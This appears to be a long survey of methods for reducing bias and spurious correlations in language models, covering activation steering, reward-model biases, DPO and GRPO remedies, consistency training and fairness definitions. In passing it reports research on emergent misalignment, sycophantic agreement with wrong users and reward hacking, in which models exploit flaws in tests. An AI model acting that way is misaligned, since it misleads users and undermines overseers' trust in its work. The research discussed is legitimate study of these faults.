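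Anderson and colleagues used steering to reduce the effect of race in TabPFN, which is a transformer that makes predictions from tables, not a language model. Their steering vector was the difference between the activations for the same person under two races, and they added a multiple of it at one layer. To create the counterfactual version of each person, they either changed race alone or had a language model also change whatever it predicted race would affect. They used two datasets, one on urinary infections in children and one on reoffending.

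That gave four vectors, each tested on both datasets. The effect of race on the predictions fell in seven of the eight combinations. In the eighth, it rose by 16.5 points at the chosen strength. Vectors from changing race alone usually gave larger reductions but could lower accuracy by around 5 points, while the others lowered it by 2 points at most.

Steering seems less suited than editing to removing a variable. Adding (−2, 0) to the activations (5, 2) and (1, 2) gives (3, 2) and (−1, 2), which are as far apart as before. Any gain in fairness must come from how later layers respond to the shifted values, which may be why the results depended so much on the steering strength. The evidence for the choice of layer was also weak, since disabling the best layer removed only 1.6% of the effect of race.

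### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Editing activations while the model runs does not change its parameters. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes an unwanted concept's directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the new task without them. It addresses side effects such as emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task like writing insecure code starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects.

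In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared their own version of CAFT with other methods in nine experiments. The unwanted traits included flattery and hate speech, but not reliance on race or sex. CAFT did worse on average than the best methods, though the error bars were wide. The leading approach is to train a removable add-on to produce the unwanted trait, attach it while the model learns the task, and then discard it. Because the add-on already supplies the trait, training pushes the model less towards learning it.

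In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object that ablation also blocks legitimate uses of a concept, and prefer to remove only the new correlation. They fine-tune the model once as usual and find the strongest single pattern in how its parameters changed. They then restart fine-tuning from the original model and remove that pattern from every update. When the training data was insecure code, this eliminated the misaligned answers and kept 98% of task performance. When it was financial advice from a right-leaning collection of Reddit posts, the method more than halved the model's political drift on other subjects.

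This method suits a spurious correlation that comes from the fine-tuning data. It helps much less with an excluded variable that the model already used before fine-tuning, because it is designed to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

### What the edits miss

Most of these methods remove only linear traces, but a language model's layers are nonlinear and could in principle use what remains. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural classifiers instead of linear ones to find the traces to remove. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can prevent every nonlinear function from recovering a variable without damaging the rest of the vector. The hiring results suggest that linear edits can be enough in practice, since the gaps in decisions nearly vanished, but they are weaker evidence that the information was gone.

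An edit can also remove information that the model should use. Moving every activation to the midpoint between those for men and women could spoil an answer about which painkillers are safe in pregnancy, and a small drop in the model's MMLU score would hardly reveal the problem. Because the edit doesn't change the model's parameters, a company can switch it on for screening résumés and off for medical questions.

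Karvonen and Marks treated race as black or white and gender as male or female. More groups require more directions, up to one fewer than the number of groups, and each additional variable, such as disability, needs its own directions. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models across 177 occupations and found that they favored female and black candidates but penalized disabled ones. An edit for race and gender alone could therefore leave a serious bias against disabled candidates in place. It might even worsen that bias, since *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse.

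Finally, these methods require access to the model's activations. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were biased, but they could test their remedy only on open models. An employer who rents a closed model has to rely on its developer to make the edit.

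## What does training on human preferences do to these correlations?

Preference training comes late in a chatbot's development and has partly corrected associations that pretraining left behind. In experiments by Hofmann and colleagues, GPT-3.5's descriptions of African Americans were far more favorable than GPT-3's, but its judgments of people who speak African American English were almost as harsh. Preference training can also strengthen correlations found in people's choices between responses.

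### What the comparisons teach

A reward model gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Most reward models learn these scores from people's comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Here σ converts log-odds into a probability, so a score 1 point higher gives a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

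After training on human preferences, any feature that is more common among the preferred responses tends to raise a response's score, whether or not it makes the response better. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) examined 30,847 judgments by 227 people in MultiPref, a public dataset. When one response was at least 50% longer than the other, people preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. Markdown formatting, such as bold text and bullet points, had almost exactly the same advantage.

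Longer responses may deserve some of this advantage, because they can be more complete. Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can't determine how much from the votes. Suppose each annotator judges responses by their perceived quality plus a bias toward long ones. If we add 1 point to the quality of every long response and subtract 1 from every annotator's bias, the probability of every vote stays the same. We can therefore learn from the votes only which annotators favor length more than others do.

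As with the restaurant reviews, more data from the same source doesn't solve the problem. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026) describes two ways a spurious feature can gain influence, however many votes there are. It can be more common among winning responses, or it can be correlated with a quality that people do want.

Reward models learn to favor agreement with the user in the same way. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that when annotators favor replies like "Yes, you are correct", a reward model learns to score agreement highly even when the user is wrong. Style can also outweigh truth. In an example from *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026), a reward model scores two answers about why leaves change color in autumn. It gives −3.05 to a short, correct answer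 and a slightly higher −3.03 to a long answer with bold text that credits an invented "autumn hormone".

Reward models also respond to demographic cues. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* that the models' preferences changed when a statement such as "I am a woman" came before otherwise identical responses. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* reports a similar test of Skywork, a widely used open reward model. The researchers scored the same response under two prompts that differed only in the race or gender mentioned. The score was about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a black one, or a man instead of a woman.

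### From scores to behavior

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty with weight β keeps the language model close to the version it started from, called the reference model. The best possible balance between score and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r(x, y)/β).

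Under this formula, a modest bias in the comparisons can become a large one in the output. An undeserved bonus of c points for some feature multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(c/β). Suppose a model signs letters with men's and women's names equally often, and bias among the annotators gives women's names a bonus of 1 point, enough to win 73% of otherwise equal comparisons. The fully trained model would use a woman's name 88% of the time with a β of 0.5, and more than 99.99% of the time with a β of 0.1.

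Direct preference optimization (DPO) is meant to achieve the same result. It treats β × log(new probability / reference probability) as a response's score and fits these scores to the recorded choices. Ferrara and colleagues tested it on signatures much like those in the example. They added a name to the end of each response and simulated the votes of 60 annotators, whose bias toward women's names averaged about 1 point. DPO raised the share of women's names from 50% to 96% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

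Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the program standardizes their scores by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive standardized scores more likely and the others less likely.

### An experiment with matched prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tests how GRPO affects demographic bias. The researchers built 2,582 counterfactual pairs of prompts from four public datasets, 1,636 about race (black or white) and 946 about gender. They used the 1,737 pairs in which both versions should get the same answer.

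The researchers began with an open 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person. This model treated the groups nearly alike but wasn't very helpful. They then did five separate GRPO runs from this model, one with ordinary GRPO and one with each of four remedies.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, as scored by the reward model on new prompts that mentioned no people. It also widened the gap between groups on DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues' set of yes-or-no decision questions. Of the five runs, it ended with the widest gap, the lowest accuracy on questions where two groups should be treated equally, and the lowest marks for open-ended answers.

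Standardizing the scores can't prevent this, because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the reward model gives a direct list 6 points and a warm, encouraging reply 4 points when the prompt mentions a man, and does the reverse when it mentions a woman. If half the answers to each prompt are lists and half are warm replies, the standardized scores are +1 for the favored style and −1 for the other under both prompts. The model learns to write lists when the prompt mentions a man and encouragement when it mentions a woman. Adding 3 points to every answer to the prompt that mentions a man would make no difference, since the average would also rise by 3.

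Skywork's scores contain both kinds of bias. Responses written for a white person scored 0.33 points higher under the white prompt than under the black one. Responses written for a black person also scored higher under the white prompt, but by only 0.15 points. The average of the two gaps, 0.24, is a constant that GRPO removes. Half the difference between them, 0.09, is a bonus for answers written for the group that the prompt mentions, and GRPO trains the model to get more of it. For gender, the bonus was 0.15.

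### Four remedies

The most direct remedy, response matching, penalizes the model when the two prompts lead to different probabilities for the next token after the same text. It also penalizes harmless differences, such as "he" and "she".

Reward symmetrization scores each answer twice. It scores the original answer under its own prompt, then swaps words like "he" and "she" and scores the result under the matching prompt about the other group. Training uses the average of the two scores, so an answer that scores well for only one group earns less reward. But averaging doesn't penalize the gap between the scores. An answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats one that scores 5 both times.

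Reward expectation matching penalizes the difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers, μ and μ′:

penalty = ½(μ − μ′)².

A reward model's scores under different prompts have no common scale. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so the model could add any constant to all its scores for one prompt and fit the comparisons equally well.

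A transformed version of this method solves the problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt, again with the demographic words swapped. Suppose the answers written for women are worth 1 point less than those written for men, and the reward model also adds 2 points to every answer scored under the man's prompt.

| Answers | Average score under the woman's prompt | Average score under the man's prompt |
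|---|---|---|
| Written for women | 4 | 6 |
| Written for men | 5 | 7 |

The simple version compares 4 with 7, a gap of 3 points, of which 2 come from the reward model's constant. Even if the answers were equally good, the simple version would measure a gap of 2 points and push the model to write worse answers for men. The transformed version compares 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, so the constant cancels and leaves the true gap of 1 point.

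All the remedies kept most of the gain in helpfulness. Three language models judged the open-ended answers. They checked whether the advice, the tone and the assumed ability of the person would stay the same for the other group, and whether the answer made needless remarks about race or gender. The transformed version did best, but each method left typical faults.

| Method | Typical faults in open-ended answers |
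|---|---|
| Response matching | Short demographic phrases, after which the two answers drift apart |
| Reward symmetrization | Whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender |
| Reward expectation matching | Identity or diversity themes for one group, and different advice |
| Transformed version | Some unrequested comments and disclaimers |

The remedies slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it. The model trained with reward expectation matching, for example, ended with a much larger DiscrimEval gap than the starting model. A stronger penalty in the transformed version narrowed the gap, but it also lowered helpfulness and scores on open-ended answers. When the researchers added training prompts where race or gender should affect the answer, the gap grew as much with the transformed version as with ordinary GRPO.

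Response matching did well on forced-choice tests but much worse in open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a "male change management executive", one model trained this way gave a fairly general job description. For a female executive, it added duties such as championing inclusion and the claim that women excel at the work because they are better listeners. The penalty compares predictions only after identical text. Once one answer includes a phrase about gender, the rest of that answer can build on it.

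On BBQ, even the model trained with ordinary GRPO looked less biased than the starting model. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have concluded that the training had reduced bias.

Judges marking the open-ended answers saw one answer at a time and had to imagine the answer for the other group, so they could have missed differences in advice when each answer was reasonable on its own. Agreement between judges was only fair, at 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because most marks were near the top. The whole experiment also used only one small model and one reward model. The measured bonus for tailored answers makes an effect in larger models plausible, but its size is unclear.

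### When the bias moves elsewhere

Reward symmetrization reduced stereotypes but produced paragraphs of commentary, so correcting one fault seems to have encouraged another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general risk. Spurious features tend to be correlated with one another, and a model that can no longer raise its score with one may use another.

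The table compares GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model without a length penalty and with the strongest one. The penalty subtracted points for each token in a response.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
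| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU questions didn't change, and neither did sycophancy, as far as the test could detect. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models score unhedged answers as confident.

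That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't separate it from others. The 15-point drop in accuracy is much more striking than the 0.04 rise in confidence, and the model may have cut words that helped it find the answer. Either way, the correction would have looked like a success to anyone who checked only the length of the answers.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed dataset of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test, however elaborate, can show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the trained model worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the dataset.

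A simple linear example shows why. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of g points per unit of length, and the features of the model's responses are normally distributed. Removing the bonus changes the trained model's average confidence by

−(g/β) × (covariance of length and confidence in the reference model's responses).

If the reference model's long responses tend to be hedged, the covariance between length and confidence is negative and confidence rises. If length and confidence are unrelated, confidence stays the same. This covariance can't be measured from the fixed dataset, because its responses come from other sources. The proof uses a linear setting of this kind, in which four reference models lead to four different outcomes even though the reward model, correction and test results are the same.

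Testing the trained model's own responses would distinguish these outcomes. A developer would train one model with the correction and one without it, then compare the true quality of their responses and the average level of every other suspect feature. Instead of training, the developer could generate many responses and keep the one with the highest reward, which takes less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two unrelated reference models.

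None of the 30 published methods they surveyed had this evidence. Five made responses worse in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues tested them again. Another 12 improved the trained model's responses, but their papers included no results for the other features. The papers on the remaining 13 included no measurement of whether the trained model improved. Some of these methods may still work. Even the recommended test covers only features someone thought to list, and it requires a measure of true quality, which is hard to get for open-ended writing.

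Two independent tests found that a popular correction for length bias can overcorrect. The correction estimates how reward varies with length across a dataset and subtracts the trend. Lamparth and colleagues found that it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four leading reward models favored the shorter ones after the correction. Shinoda and colleagues tested the same correction on pairs where the better response was either plainer or more elaborate than the other. For one reward model, accuracy rose from 50% to 80% when the better response was plainer and fell from 88% to 60% when it was more elaborate. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the correction mostly replaced one bias with its opposite.

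Ferrara and colleagues saw a bias move from length to Markdown when they used a version of DPO that penalizes length, with the penalty at its published strength. Answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained Markdown, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO.

### Correcting the reward model

Some methods change how the reward model learns. Wang and colleagues sort responses into bins by the unwanted feature, such as length, and penalize differences in the distribution of reward between bins. They measure these differences with maximum mean discrepancy, as Veitch and colleagues did for classifiers. A second version applies the penalty separately to winning and losing responses.

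To test the method on sycophancy, they wrote prompts in which an unsure user suggests the correct answer, and put "Yes, you are right" at the start of the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected response the other 20%. They report that the method reduced sycophancy in this test, and length bias and discrimination in others. But equal distributions don't guarantee counterfactual invariance for rewards, just as they don't for classifiers. It also seems unwise to make reward entirely independent of length, because some questions need long answers.

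*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* limits differences between demographic groups instead. For each comparison, the reward model assigns a probability to the response that people preferred, and the demographic-parity version requires the average of this probability to be nearly equal across groups. On US employment data, this cut the gap from 0.037 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. The paper also reports less bias in language models and proves that a fairer reward leads to a fairer trained model.

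Its definition of fairness, however, allows a reward model to reproduce annotators' biases. If annotators preferred condescending answers for one group, a reward model that reproduced their choices with equal confidence for every group would pass. Its version of counterfactual fairness is also weaker than the one Kusner and colleagues defined, because it compares only groups with the same value of a permitted attribute, such as age.

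A finished reward model can also be edited without retraining. Shinoda and colleagues look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model scores a new response, they set those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values.

The edit avoided the large losses that the length corrections caused, but its effects were small. On pairs where the better response was plainer, one reward model's accuracy rose from 46% to 48%, and another's fell from 50% to 49%. Language models trained on the edited scores usually won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. But their responses were about as long as before, so the gain doesn't show that the edit removed length bias.

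### Correcting the comparisons

Other methods mostly keep the training objective and add better comparisons. One kind is a tie, a pair of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. The program picks the winner at random, so the model does best by giving both responses the same score. This is a version of counterfactual data augmentation for preferences.

Some ties are more useful than others. If the model's scores for the two responses differ by m, the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). The correction is zero when the scores are equal and reaches 76% of its maximum when they differ by 2 points. Moya and colleagues therefore train on the ties with the largest score differences.

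One test of this used a model with 1 billion parameters that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better, while seven other facts, such as the age of the building, were only correlated with quality. When those correlations were reversed, accuracy was 92% with 500 selected ties and 75% with ties chosen at random. In a second task, the spurious feature was the number of emojis in a response, and the figures were 68% and 59%.

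The method needs a way to change the spurious features and nothing else. This is easy with emojis, but it is much harder to change the race of someone describing their life without changing other details. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require a list of spurious features. A language model lists the qualities that matter, such as factual accuracy, and edits responses to improve or worsen one of them at a time. This method also adds pairs of responses that differ mainly in other ways and labels them as ties. It depends on the language model correctly identifying what makes a response good.

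Ferrara and colleagues keep the comparisons but allow for bias in the votes. Their version of DPO adds one term to the formula:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θ(δ₁ − δ₂)).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses, δ is 1 if a response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ is the annotators' bias, which the program estimates during training. A vote that the bias could explain then affects the model less, and a vote against the bias affects it more. After training, the developer discards θ, much as Riché and colleagues discard the add-on that absorbs an unwanted trait.

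In the test with signatures, the new method left women's names at 55% instead of 96%, and names typical of black people at 61% instead of 99%. The results were even better in a model with 8 billion parameters, at 49% and 56%. On the real votes in MultiPref, ordinary DPO lengthened the smaller model's responses from 289 to 385 tokens, and the new method removed about half of that increase.

The votes don't show how much of the preference for length is deserved, so nobody can say whether half is the right amount. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference model, which preserves any existing bias. A developer can set another target, such as an even split between men's and women's names. The method therefore suits an excluded variable when the developer knows what the output should look like and a program can detect the variable in each response.

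### Rewarding less biased answers

Whether reinforcement learning increases bias depends on the reward. In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) trained a small reward model to detect bias. Language models picked the most and least biased sentences from sets of four, and the researchers turned these choices into scores. They used the reward model to train Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO.

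The average toxicity of the model's text on BOLD, a set of prompts about different groups, fell from 0.029 to 0.014. DPO lowered it only to 0.022, and PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning that uses a second network to predict scores, lowered it only to 0.027. On BBQ questions without enough information to answer, the share of correct responses rose from 27.5% to 31.2%, which is still below the third that random guessing would get. Some of the sentences used to train the reward model also came from BBQ. When the experiment was repeated on a Llama model, all three methods made its BBQ results worse.

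This reward scores each response separately, so a model could get high scores by giving men and women polite but different advice, the kind of difference the matched-prompt experiment measured. The method is therefore better suited to reducing insults and open stereotypes than to making a model ignore a variable.

### Training for consistency

If a version of the prompt without the unwanted cue exists, the model's own response to it can serve as the training target. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Nam and Demszky, 2026) uses DPO to train a model to prefer the reasoning it produces when a prompt contains no irrelevant social context.

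*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to prompts in which users state their beliefs. One method trains the model to respond as it would without the irrelevant cue, and the other trains its internal activations to match those it would have without the cue. Both reduced sycophancy in Gemini 2.5 Flash by about the same amount. The targets come from the model being trained, so they don't become outdated as a fixed set of examples would. The trained model also doesn't need a second conversation, which the blinded copy in Christian and Mazor's experiments required.

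The approach is limited by the quality of the model's response to the clean prompt. It can also suppress harmless differences, such as a change of pronoun, if it requires the responses to match too closely.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), in contrast, found that its consistency methods increased sycophancy, although they reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The paper suggests that reward hacking relies on narrow tricks that vary from case to case, while agreeing with the user is a simple strategy that works almost everywhere. In support, it reports that two models of different sizes disagreed roughly ten times as much in the reward-hacking tests as in the sycophancy tests.

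The choice of target may explain the conflict. Irpan and colleagues compare a prompt that contains the user's opinion with one that doesn't, so a model that agrees with the user only when it sees the opinion has to change. If every version of the prompt contained the opinion, a model that always agreed would already be consistent, and training could only reinforce that agreement. The two studies also used different models, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. Developers can check whether consistency training has increased sycophancy by measuring it again afterward, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* recommends even for models that have already had preference training.

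## When should a model use the variable after all, and who decides?

Every remedy so far tries to stop a model from using a variable, but sometimes the right answer depends on that variable, as it did for the pregnant woman who asked about painkillers. A model that ignored sex would also get American draft law wrong, because the draft applies only to men.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that fairness research has neglected such cases. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 were based on the idea that a fair model treats groups alike. In an informal check in January 2025, Google's Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch first when they asked it for actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes.

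### Can models tell when a difference matters?

Their benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the correct answer singles out one group, and in the other half it treats both groups alike. Four sets concern facts. For example, one question asks whether a shop that bans headwear could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap or a hijab. American employers must make reasonable allowances for religion, so the correct answer is the cap. The other four concern values, such as whether someone should try to raise the share of black or white Americans in an occupation.

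Difference awareness is the share of correct answers among questions that call for a distinction between groups. Contextual awareness falls when the model also draws distinctions where the groups should be treated alike. It is the number of correct distinctions divided by the sum of correct distinctions and these unwarranted ones. Suppose 1,000 questions call for a distinction and another 1,000 don't. A model that singles out the correct group in 600 of the first set and singles out any group in 200 of the second scores 0.6 on difference awareness and 600/800, or 0.75, on contextual awareness. Random guessing scores a third on both.

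Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on the older fairness tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval, but rarely above 0.75 on either new measure, difference awareness or contextual awareness. Models with better general knowledge scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness.

Prompts that warned against bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every test. The effect was larger on questions about values, but some models also reversed correct factual answers. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would deny it when told to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to recognize differences also made them draw more distinctions where they shouldn't.

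Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested newer models on the value questions. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, did on the questions about affirmative action in employment. The last column can be calculated from the overall accuracies they report because each kind of question makes up half the set.

| Prompt | Correct when the answer singles out a group | Correct when the answer treats groups alike |
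|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 77% | 44% |
| Question repeated, with a request to be unbiased | 5% | 100% |
| Model first decides whether group membership matters | 90% | 14% |
| Same, but researchers supply the correct decision | 92% | 80% |

Asking the model to be unbiased made it recommend equal treatment almost every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models know about group differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. Their remedy splits the task into two steps, as in the third row. With this remedy, the model decided that group membership mattered in 97% of these questions, so it had mostly replaced one habit with another. The last row is more encouraging because GPT-5.6 Luna could usually act on a correct decision about whether groups differ, although it couldn't make that decision reliably. *DART* (2026) treats the decision as a separate task,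 in which a model only classifies whether a correct answer requires recognizing real differences.

These scores depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on the affirmative-action questions with 22 combinations of prompts, and the model's difference awareness ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

The scores also depend on the values of whoever wrote the answers. Wang and colleagues count a minority group as needing help in an occupation if the job pays at least 25% more than the median wage and the group's share of its workers is less than three quarters of its share of the whole workforce. The questions that call for equal treatment all involve jobs that pay at least 15% less than the median. A model could therefore get full marks by favoring the minority group for every well-paid job, without knowing which groups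 are underrepresented in it. An opponent of affirmative action would consider the 5% in the table the best score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may reject these values, and let users pick the sets that suit them.

### Invariant, dependent and agnostic prompts

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a paper by Meta researchers, makes the same decision for each of its matched pairs of prompts, using three labels.

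| Label | What good answers to the two prompts have in common | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
| Dependent | They use the attribute, so their content differs | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | They may use the attribute or leave it out | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

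A pair counts as dependent if the attribute makes one version impossible, changes which people belong on a list, alters a health or risk assessment, or affects which resources are available. Such cases seem uncommon even in medicine, where only 87 of the 1,144 pairs based on health questions were dependent. A language model labeled the pairs under a policy that the researchers wrote with domain experts. The policy makes "invariant" the default for positively framed requests and requires the model to cite the specific content that should differ whenever it labels a pair "dependent".

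Reasonable people could disagree with some of the results. In one invariant pair, a user asks how to reach a long-term savings goal and mentions being black in one version and white in the other. One trained model told the black user about workshops and savings programs at black-led organizations, and told the white user that race had no bearing on saving. Under the invariant label, this difference is a fault. The answer to the black user included some dubious statistics about race, but many people would still want to hear about the workshops.

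The researchers accept that their labels rest on contestable judgments. They plan to release the pairs but not the scoring rubrics or the dataset splits, because they don't want to present their view of which prompts are invariant as the truth. That is a fair reason for caution, but withholding the rubrics and splits also makes the judgments harder for others to check or challenge.

### Acceptable and unacceptable routes

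A single label for a whole prompt can be too crude, because an attribute may affect an outcome in several ways. Path-specific fairness removes the attribute's influence only along the causal paths that someone has judged unacceptable.

Suppose an employer scores applicants for an engineering job. A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effect. In this case, three routes lead from sex to the score. One goes through having an engineering degree, and another goes through career breaks. The third is a direct arrow from sex to the score, because the scorer marks women down.

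| Route from sex to score | How men and women differ | Effect on the score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the degree | 60% of men and 40% of women have one | 20 points added | 4 points |
| Through a career break | 10% of men and 30% of women have had one | 10 points deducted | 2 points |
| Direct | The scorer penalizes women | 3 points deducted | 3 points |

If the employer accepts only the route through the degree, the total gap should shrink from 9 points to 4. The direct effect is easy to remove by giving every woman 3 points back. For career breaks, the employer has to estimate what would have happened if each woman had been a man. Suppose anyone who would have taken a break as a man would also have taken one as a woman. Then only a third of the women with breaks would have had one as men, so their expected deduction falls from 10 points to 3.3. Each of these women gets another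 6.7 points back, which averages 2 points across all women.

Alternatively, the employer could ignore career breaks for everyone. This closes the same 2-point gap without guessing how applicants' lives might have gone differently, but it discards any information a break gives about an applicant's skills.

A paired test that changes only the name on a résumé would detect the direct penalty and miss the other 6 points. Under full counterfactual fairness, all 9 would count as unfair. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same employer without either making a mistake, and the diagram doesn't determine which of them is right. If schools steer girls away from engineering, some people will also object to the effect that runs through the degree, although the employer still needs engineers.

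*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies this idea to text about invented people. In its example, an analyst needs fictional applicants to test an employment service. The analyst gives a language model each person's sex and age and asks for education, employment and salary. Sex is allowed to affect salary through education, including when education affects salary through employment. It is not allowed to affect salary directly or through employment alone.

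Their method has five steps:

1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. A statistical model, fitted to survey data, estimates how those variables are related in the real population.
3. The program takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove, and the program adjusts the data to match. It preserves ranks, so a woman who earns more than 70% of comparable women gets a salary above that of 70% of comparable men.
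5. The program draws a set of values from the adjusted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

Okanović and colleagues tested this with four language models on three American surveys and an artificial population whose true effects they knew. When they removed every effect, no significant gap between groups remained in any of 20 comparisons. Part of the salary gap remained, as intended, when they allowed the route through education.

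The four models gave very similar results, as expected, since the program had chosen each person's education and salary before the model wrote anything. The experiments therefore don't test whether a language model can separate acceptable from unacceptable routes in its own decisions. The method suits invented people better than real ones, whose education and salary a recruiter can't redraw. It also needs representative data and a correct diagram, and a misplaced arrow could make it remove the wrong effect.

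### What fairness conditions cost

Someone who prefers to compare groups has to choose between conditions that usually conflict. Suppose a lender approves a share t of the people who would repay and a share f of those who would default. Equalized odds requires t and f to be the same in every group. If a share p of a group would repay, the group's approval rate is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p.

Two groups with repayment rates p₁ and p₂ then have approval rates that differ by

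(t − f)(p₁ − p₂).

If a lender approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default, whatever their group, then it approves 76% of a group in which 80% would repay and 62% of a group in which 60% would. Demographic parity requires the two groups' approval rates to be equal. With the same lending standards for both groups, that happens only if the groups repay equally often or if the lender approves those who would repay and those who would default at the same rate, in which case its decisions carry no information about who will repay.

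Excluding a predictive variable can also reduce accuracy. For example, a lender might know only which of two equally large groups each applicant belongs to.

| Repayment rates | Accuracy using the group | Accuracy without it | Extra cross-entropy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 70% | 70% | 0.03 bits |
| 80% and 40% | 70% | 60% | 0.12 bits |

In the first case, most people in both groups repay, so the most accurate rule approves everyone whether or not the lender knows the group. In the second, a lender who knows the group approves only the first group, and a lender who doesn't know it approves everyone. Excluding the variable makes decisions less accurate only when it would have changed some of them. But it makes the predicted probabilities worse in both cases, which matters to a lender who uses them to set interest rates.

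For the best possible model, the increase in cross-entropy is exactly the information that the excluded variable A adds about the outcome Y once the model knows the permitted features X:

H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A).

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. Good proxies make this difference small, because X already contains most of what A would add. Hiding a variable therefore harms prediction least when it is least effective. Stricter conditions usually reduce performance more, as Hardt and colleagues found with American credit scores.

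A model can lose accuracy without making worse decisions. In the earlier hiring example, a model that stops copying the biased managers will predict their scores less accurately but judge applicants better. In the loan case with prejudiced employers, however, the defaults are real, and excluding group membership makes the lender pay for part of an injustice that other people caused.

### Equal treatment or equal outcomes?

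Whether the lender should pay is a moral question. One answer is that decisions should treat people alike regardless of group. Gao and colleagues, whose audit found that most recent models favored black and female candidates, conclude that a screener that favors either side "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment." On this view, an applicant shouldn't lose a job to make up for someone else's injustice. Equal treatment is also easy to test with counterfactual pairs, and it doesn't let developers decide which groups deserve help.

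Wang and colleagues object that blindness means ignoring past discrimination, so that gaps with unfair causes start to look natural. They appeal to John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should be arranged to benefit the least advantaged most. They also cite medical research in which models that used race could correct racial disparities better than models that didn't. The engineering example supports part of their case, since a scorer perfectly blind to sex would still leave two thirds of the gap.

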